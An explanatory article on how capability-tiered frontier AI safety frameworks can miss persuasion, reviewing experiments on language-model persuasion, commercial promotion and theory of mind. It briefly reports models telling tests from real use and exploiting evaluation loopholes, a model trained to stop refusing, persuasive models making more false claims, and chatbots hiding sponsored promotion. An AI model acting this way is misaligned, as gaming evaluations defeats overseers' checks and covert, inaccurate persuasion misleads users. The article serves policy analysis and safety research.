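# Inverted capability orderings and capability-tiered AI safety frameworks

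## How capability tiers work and what order they assume

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold must get stronger safeguards. Models that fall between the same two thresholds form a capability tier, and the developer treats them alike.

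This arrangement can depend on the order in which abilities arrive. If safeguards against one danger start only when a model gains some other ability, that ability must come before the danger. In an inverted ordering, an ability reaches a harmful level before the ability that would have triggered safeguards against it. The main candidate is persuasion, meaning changing what a person believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Language models became persuasive, and good at inferring beliefs and emotions from text, before they could carry out long projects or physical work.

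The first company framework appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea of such frameworks. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds.

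### The if-then commitment

A framework works through if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must hold the model back until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in a policy paper in *Science*.

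Karnofsky's running example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He calls the ability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent, and pictures an amateur with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

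The developer first tests the model. The ideal test would compare beginners trying to build the weapon with the model's help against beginners who had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators substitute laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the weapon or, most commonly when Karnofsky wrote, questions about biology and chemistry.

The developer then compares the result with the threshold. Because the substitute tests are easier than the real task, a model that fails one almost certainly cannot do the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

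The safeguards come last, and in this example there are two kinds. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting the dangerous advice from the model. Security safeguards stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can put neither kind in place should not deploy the model or even store it.

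Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the same structure in risk-management terms. They say a framework should pair each risk indicator with a control indicator, so that when a measure of danger reaches a given level, a measure of protection must reach a corresponding level. The developer should justify each pair with a model of how the harm would happen, and leave a safety margin because dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly.

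Capability tiers are attractive mainly because, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out, predefined thresholds establish who acts and how without a prediction of when. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can therefore sign the same commitment, and the second group will expect it to require little of them beyond testing. But the commitment may still assume that capabilities arrive in a particular order, depending on how the developer links thresholds to safeguards.

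### One ladder, or a threshold for each risk

On a single ladder, each model has one overall level, which determines all of its safeguards. Anthropic's original policy worked this way, with each "AI Safety Level" corresponding to one set of safeguards and each higher level to a stricter set (Anthropic, 2026).

When each risk has its own threshold, developers can respond to each one separately. A model might need strict protection against weapons misuse but no special protection against cyberattacks, because it is still poor at them.

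A tiered framework needs a rule for when a model moves up, and both obvious rules have drawbacks. If any dangerous ability is enough, a model that becomes unusually persuasive triggers all of the next tier's safeguards, including expensive protection against theft of the weights. Most of these safeguards have little to do with persuasion, so a developer will not want to pay for them. If only certain named abilities count, such as help with weapons, the persuasive model stays in the lower tier, with no added safeguards, until it also becomes good at helping with weapons.

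Separate thresholds avoid this dilemma, but the framework then covers only the risks that somebody has thought of and listed. For each one, somebody also has to build a test and choose a response.

### The uncovered period

A little arithmetic makes the gap easier to discuss. Let D be the date on which an ability becomes harmful, and T the date on which safeguards against it start. The uncovered period is

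max(0, T − D).

If safeguards start before the ability becomes harmful, T − D is negative and the uncovered period is zero. Otherwise, the uncovered period is the number of months that the ability can do harm while the framework requires no safeguards against it.

In a hypothetical case, a model family becomes harmfully persuasive at month 12, but the developer's framework puts safeguards against persuasion in a tier that only a weapons-related ability can trigger. The models gain that ability at month 30, so the safeguards arrive 18 months late. If the weapons ability had happened to arrive at month 10, the same framework would have left no gap, and nobody would have noticed that its coverage depended on the order in which the abilities appeared.

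Eighteen months is also a minimum, because it assumes that the safeguards starting at month 30 work against persuasion, and they may not. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard, in force for some models since May 2025, mainly covers chemical and biological weapons, and the company built classifiers under it to block content of concern. A filter for weapons chemistry would presumably let a manipulative conversation through. In that case, T for persuasion has not arrived, whatever tier the model is in.

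It helps to split T into parts. Let C be the date on which the model reaches the threshold, m the months before a test reveals this, and s the months the developer then needs to install safeguards. Then T = C + m + s, and the uncovered period is

max(0, (C − D) + m + s).

So a threshold placed where harm begins (C = D) is m + s months too late. If testing takes three months and installation two, the model must reach the threshold at least five months before it becomes harmful. Those five months are Karnofsky's buffer, expressed in time. Faster progress makes the buffer harder to set correctly, since a model changes more in five months than it used to.

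The arithmetic makes two simplifications that matter for persuasion. First, it treats D as a single date, which is roughly right for a weapon that either works or does not, but much less so for an influence that shifts many people a little. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents, which he thinks people may handle best by noticing and reacting. Second, it counts a period as "uncovered" whenever the framework requires nothing, even though consumer law, a company's usage rules or an ordinary product team may still act. Someone who believes that persuasion never belonged in a catastrophic-risk framework can therefore accept every number above and still reasonably reply that the 18 months were someone else's responsibility.

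### Four ways to miss an early ability

In the formula, a gap can also arise because C belongs to the wrong ability, doesn't exist, or comes too late, or because m is too long. In the table, persuasion still becomes harmful at month 12, and the date given for each failure is invented.

| How the framework misses persuasion | What happens | T | Months uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bundled trigger | Safeguards start when models gain a weapons-related ability | 30 | 18 |
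| Missing domain | No entry for persuasion exists until a revision adds one | 36 | 24 |
| Threshold above the harmful level | Models reach the persuasion threshold eight months after harm begins | 20 | 8 |
| Late measurement | Models cross a well-placed threshold at month 12, but results take five months | 17 | 5 |

The ladder's natural weakness is the **bundled trigger**. A framework with separate thresholds can also have one, for example if a developer examines manipulation only in models that already count as highly autonomous.

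The natural weakness of the list is that it can miss a domain. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks mostly keep to predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Persuasion, however, was already a known risk. METR's comparison lists advanced persuasion as a familiar threat that some developers evaluate, but only two of the twelve frameworks it covers, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, name manipulation or persuasion among their risks. Developers who left persuasion out more likely chose to do so than overlooked it.

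The third failure, a **threshold above the harmful level**, is hard to diagnose from outside because so many thresholds are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept, and the developers' thresholds often rest on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that thresholds also differ substantially between developers, so they are probably not all set at the right level. As one correction, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-led project set the level at which staff must report an ability below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

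A threshold can also be too high because it is set for one ability at a time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which deals with AI systems escaping human control, observes that individual thresholds do not usually account for compounding, where moderate levels of two abilities are dangerous together. This also applies to persuasion. A model that argues about as well as a good salesperson might stay under any persuasion threshold, but become more dangerous once it can also remember each customer and keep the conversation going for weeks.

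**Late measurement** is the best documented of the four, because a developer has described it happening. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. In the terms used above, it refused to let m count, where a less careful developer would have waited.

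Dangerous abilities of any kind may be recognised or declared late. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes psychological manipulation among the abilities that need testing, says that unexpected abilities often come to light after deployment and that current tests cannot rule out a harmful ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 partly by saying that it had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

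### The order that frameworks leave unstated

Most frameworks don't state the order in which they expect abilities to arrive. The nine common elements that METR found across company policies include thresholds, safeguards, conditions for halting and the timing of tests, but not a forecast of sequence. Readers have to infer the assumed order from a framework's structure. If safeguards against persuasion depend on a weapons threshold, the design works only when models become good at weapons first, early enough to leave time for testing and installation. If each ability has its own threshold, abilities can arrive in any order, as long as someone can detect each one before it does harm.

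This kind of inference shows what must be true for a framework to work, which can differ from what its writers believed. A company that leaves out persuasion may expect it to come late, think it is not catastrophic, or not know how to test it. The designers certainly did not expect all abilities to rise together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that dangerous abilities may appear before general intelligence, however it is defined, and that this is why frameworks use specific abilities as triggers.

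People's expectations about social abilities in particular varied widely. The oldest guide is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests with comparative ease, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. He argued that natural selection has had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving but very little to perfect abstract thought, so abstract thought is easier to copy.

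Moravec extended the idea in a 1998 essay, now in the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He imagined human abilities as a landscape and advancing computers as a flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. He put locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction" on the highest peaks, which he thought would stay dry for up to another half century. In this order, machines gain social skills at about the same time as physical ones, and well after they can prove theorems. A framework writer who trusted it would have had no reason to address persuasion early.

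How hard a task is for humans is not a reliable guide to how hard it is for AI. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a weaker form of the paradox, that the two correlate weakly at best. Arvind Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, arguing that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it looks true because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. He also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, where AI suddenly improved around 2012. Narayanan's criticism seems right as far as prediction goes. If human difficulty is such a poor predictor of machine difficulty, then the human sense that charm is harder than chemistry was never good evidence about which would come first.

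On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might have very strange results. University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI troubles him more than an intentional takeover. His 2023 prediction has limited bearing on frameworks because it compares persuasion with general intelligence, which no framework uses as its trigger. It leaves open whether persuasion would come before or after the ability to help with weapons.

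Others guessed the reverse, that superhuman mathematics and programming would arrive long before superhuman persuasion. One reason, which comes from Moravec, is that human survival and reproduction have long depended on persuading other people, so humans are already very good at it and hard to beat. Another is that a computer can check a proof or run a program at once, which lets a model learn from millions of results, whereas finding out whether somebody has really changed their mind is slow. Narayanan makes a similar observation about law, where no system can instantly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments for a model to learn from.

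Both camps were predicting superhuman ability, but D in the uncovered-period formula does not require it. A model that persuades no better than an ordinary person might be harmful if it does so cheaply and with millions of people at once. Harmful persuasion could therefore come first, followed by superhuman mathematics and then superhuman persuasion. Even if the guess about mathematics is correct, it does not guarantee that a framework will be ready in time.

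"Inverted ordering" does not appear to be an established term. Wilson's *Capability Inversion* uses the nearest phrase, "capability inversion", for a different pattern, in which Anthropic's smallest model resisted manipulative requests better than its larger ones. Researchers usually call AI capabilities "jagged", by which Bengio and colleagues mean that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. This idea overlaps with inverted ordering, but jaggedness is a property of a model, while an inverted ordering is a mismatch between a model and a set of rules. A very jagged model can still fit its rules if every dangerous ability has its own threshold. Strictly, only a bundled trigger produces an inverted ordering, because a missing domain, a threshold that is too high or test results that come too late would leave persuasion uncovered even if it had been the last ability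 to develop.

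## Persuasion: how far language models change people's minds

The uncovered-period formula depends on D, the date an ability becomes harmful, and nobody has measured D for persuasion. Researchers have measured how far a conversation with a model moves people's opinions, and whether human persuaders move them as far.

Most of these experiments follow the same procedure. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings without the persuasive chat. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on the scale.

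The largest set of such experiments ran in Britain from December 2024 to May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 adults about 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points toward the position they argued for. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 percent.

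### Size, post-training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, post-training, instructions and the information they had about the participant. Post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, shapes how the model behaves.

| What changed | Points gained |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
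| A reward model choosing each reply, open-source models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add only 3.2 points, less than this update did. A developer that tests for persuasion only when it trains a bigger model could miss such a gain.

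Among open-source models that the researchers had post-trained identically, larger models were still more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in computation adding 1.8 points. They found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies post-train in different and undisclosed ways.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that larger models bring smaller and smaller gains for one-off messages. The results for conversations are compatible with this, because a fixed gain for every tenfold increase in computation is already a diminishing return on each extra unit. A conversation also probably gives a larger model more chances to use its knowledge.

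The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. Using a reward model worked better. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's belief. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o.

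Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite about training methods. They trained a model of the same size, first on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, then on persuasive arguments, and had 835 Americans read its texts. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive by about a third of a standard deviation, but a further stage that taught it to prefer winning arguments added nothing. The results may differ because participants read fixed texts instead of conversing with the model. Both teams made a small model more persuasive through cheap, targeted training, so this ability is not confined to the largest developers.

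Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies by writing them into the models' instructions. Giving people facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, as did deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judging and draws out personal experience.

Commentators have worried more about personal data than about anything else on the list, but the evidence that using it makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring.

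The main contrary result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They staged 600 ten-minute debates in which 900 people faced either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were told the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when they debated a person who lacked it. The same information did not make human debaters more persuasive.

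That study also found that, leaving aside ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time. Newspapers and researchers often quote this figure, which is easy to misread as a success rate. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data only just reached statistical significance. The much larger British experiments tried several kinds of personalisation and never found a gain above one point, so it is safer to conclude that personalisation has a small effect.

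### More claims, and more false ones

Facts and evidence persuade people because of their quantity. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that whatever made a model more persuasive also tended to make it produce more claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

The claims also became less reliable. Across all the conversations, 81 percent were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. This version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The researchers estimated that a model with the best combination of training, prompting and personal data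 would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be false.

False claims appear to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims presumably runs short of accurate ones. Training on successful conversations made the open-source models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

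### What nine points mean in an audience

If 1,000 people's agreement with a policy averaged 50 out of 100, a conversation with the average model in the British experiments would raise that average to 59.4. This could happen if everyone moved about nine points, or if 235 people moved 40 points and the other 765 did not move.

Language models probably sway some people much more than others. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them for a new rating after each message. Of the 84 people, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 shifted a long way early on and then moved partly back.

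The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. With the same fading, the imaginary audience's average would fall to about 53.8 after a month. If only ten of the 1,000 had talked to the model, the group's average would have risen by less than a tenth of a point even on the first day.

A shift in points also doesn't measure how many votes would change. A person can move 15 points, from 20 to 35, and still oppose the policy, while a 10-point move from 45 to 55 is enough to change sides.

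### From opinions to actions

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Three to five rounds of dialogue shifted candidate preferences by more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

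Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots worked best on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, and that factual arguments worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. The chatbots sometimes got facts wrong despite instructions to be truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because they have more information about some subjects than others.

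The results above measure what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first study, after a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral. In the second study, which used new persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

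Different models and strategies were best at changing opinions and at getting people to sign petitions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects in either study. Supplying information about the issue was the best way to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, although it still worked. The petition conversations mostly mobilised people who already agreed, whereas opinion changes came mostly from people who didn't.

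This limits what a framework writer can conclude from the earlier findings. A developer could test whether its model changes opinions, find that a new version does so no better than the old one, and still release a version that is better at getting people to act.

### Models against human persuaders

Until 2025, most of the evidence suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed with 4,829 participants that messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could shift policy opinions about as well as human-written ones. Salvi and colleagues staged debates in which GPT-4, without personal data, was statistically indistinguishable from a human opponent in persuasiveness.

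Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. This is the best summary of the early evidence, but it was out of date when it appeared in December 2025 because the search for studies had ended in May. Seven of its twelve estimates concern single messages, and five concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The results also varied widely between studies, so the near-zero average does not mean that models and people were equally persuasive for every model and in every setting.

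*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who were paid when they succeeded. People took a ten-question quiz, with money for correct answers, while a persuader argued for a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human.

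The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer. People working alone got 70 percent of the questions right, but only 62 percent when a human misled them and 55 percent when Claude did. Another model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as human persuaders overall and beat them only when arguing for wrong answers.

However, Claude's lead of about 13 points on the first question shrank by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' results stayed level. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its later advice less often, but they did not react to human persuaders in the same way.

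*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The study set recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against four groups of people in 18,978 conversations. All human participants except the randomly chosen online workers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

- Against 132 ordinary online workers, the AI was ahead by 8.2 points.
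- Against 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, it was ahead by 5.6 points.
- Against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, it was ahead by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.
- Against 19 professional canvassers, who typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them, it was ahead by 5.9 points.

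The AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. No individual human reliably did better than the AI's average.

In a separate test with real money, each participant received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

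Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain, using words like "completely" and "totally". But in the later experiments the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

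So a model wins by saying far more than a world champion in the same time, and it is not obviously the better arguer sentence for sentence. The speed advantage is real in a text chat, because deployers have no reason to slow the model down. It might matter less in speech, where a listener can take in only so much, but the researchers did not test speech.

| AI persuader | Human comparison | Result | Source |
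| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, single messages | Human-written messages | About level | Bai and colleagues |
| GPT-4, debate | Ordinary people | Level without personal data, ahead with it | Salvi and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | Ordinary people, paid for success | Ahead | Liu and colleagues |
| Models of 2025 and 2026, chat | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | Ahead | Hackenburg and colleagues |
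| The 2025 and 2026 models at human speed and length | Coached elite debaters | Level | Hackenburg and colleagues |

Models were therefore about as persuasive as ordinary people by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. They were more persuasive than ordinary people by October 2024, when the version of Claude used in the quiz experiment came out. In text conversations, they were more persuasive than experts by the time of the experiments that began in October 2025.

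These are the dates of the models and experiments that supply the evidence, and the abilities may have come earlier. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which removed most of what later proved to be AI's main advantage. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points in the British experiments, while elite debaters later moved people 8.3 points. The issues and control groups differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model could have beaten experts by the spring of 2025.

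"Experts" also has a narrow meaning here. The humans were strangers to the people they tried to persuade and had to type their messages live, without pasting in prepared answers. Nobody has run the same contest against experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or against a friend or family doctor whom the listener already trusts.

### Does it work outside a paid survey?

One reason to worry less about these results is that nearly all the participants were paid to read what the model wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot, which are the conversations that persuade most. Messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than skill for mass influence.

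People may also resist persuasion when they suspect a motive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes three-round chats in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. It was less convincing to people who thought it was politically biased. But participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still shifted their views.

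Persuasion fades more than the one-month figures suggest. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to the AI or to a human persuader, amateur or expert, five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the participants in the charity experiment got another £1 to divide, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' still had a detectable effect.

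An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close contest, but only if a campaign reached a large share of the voters, and the other side would presumably have a chatbot too. These numbers give some support to the view that persuasion does not belong among catastrophic risks, because the influence is modest, it fades, and other people can counter it.

But these results come from single conversations, and many people now talk to chatbots every day. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The quiz experiment suggests that people learn to discount a model that misleads them, but participants could easily check trivia answers against what they already knew, which is harder to do with a claim about immigration or tax. The experiments also don't cover people who have come to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Only a few of the experiments separate fair from unfair influence,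 which Google DeepMind studied directly with 10,101 participants.

Models may also influence people without being instructed to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, some with instructions to persuade and some without. In ordinary advice conversations, all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would qualify. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

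The attention objection is weakest in shopping, where people start the conversation because they want advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people picked one, hardly more than chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent picked one. Results were similar for all five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

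Only 22 percent of people who talked to the chatbot promoting sponsored books reported any bias. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide the promotion, it persuaded fewer people, 40.7 percent, but only 15 percent reported any bias.

The stakes were low, since the books were free and most people would have taken a dollar instead. But the experiment didn't require unusual attention or a lasting change of mind, because the sale happens at the end of the chat. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience a political campaign would have to find.

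## Reading people: inferring beliefs, traits and emotions from text

Social inference means working out what a person believes, wants or is like from what they say or do. Affect-reading means recognising a person's emotional state from text, voice or face. Researchers use different tests for language models' ability to infer beliefs, traits and emotions, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

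### Beliefs

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to track what other people know, want and believe. The standard test is a false-belief task, in which a character believes something the test-taker knows is false.

Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) gives the example of a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ___, and the right answer is "popcorn". In the other, she phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of ___, and the right answer is "chocolate". A model that answers only from the bag's real contents gets the second sentence wrong.

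A model could also get both sentences right by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore wrote three more versions in which Sam's belief is true: she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. He then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions. This made eight stories with two sentences each, and a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly to solve the task. A model choosing at random between the two snacks would do this about once in 65,000 attempts.

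Kosinski gave 40 tasks of this kind to 11 models. Half involved misleading containers, and half something that moves while its owner is away, such as a cat that goes from a basket to a box. The smaller and older models solved none. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 20 percent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as well as six-year-old children do. The scoring was stricter than psychologists normally use with people, so the comparison with children may understate GPT-4's ability.

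*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people using five kinds of test. GPT-4, tested mainly in April 2023, did better than people at recognising irony, hints and misdirection. Both got almost everything right on the false-belief test.

GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just bought new curtains, and calls them horrible. GPT-4 could tell that Jill would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't include this information. When they instead asked whether she more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Its low score seems to have come from caution, probably caused by training to avoid unsupported claims.

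Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the faux pas stories, but on new stories it gave much the same answers whether the speaker seemed to know the awkward fact or the story gave no clue. It apparently tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which is correct whenever there is a faux pas.

In more recent work, models have to create beliefs in others as well as detect them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a cupboard when it is somewhere else. The models had to control who saw what by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Some goals concerned what one character thought another believed. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat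 the human participants, 40 online workers who had first passed two easy tasks.

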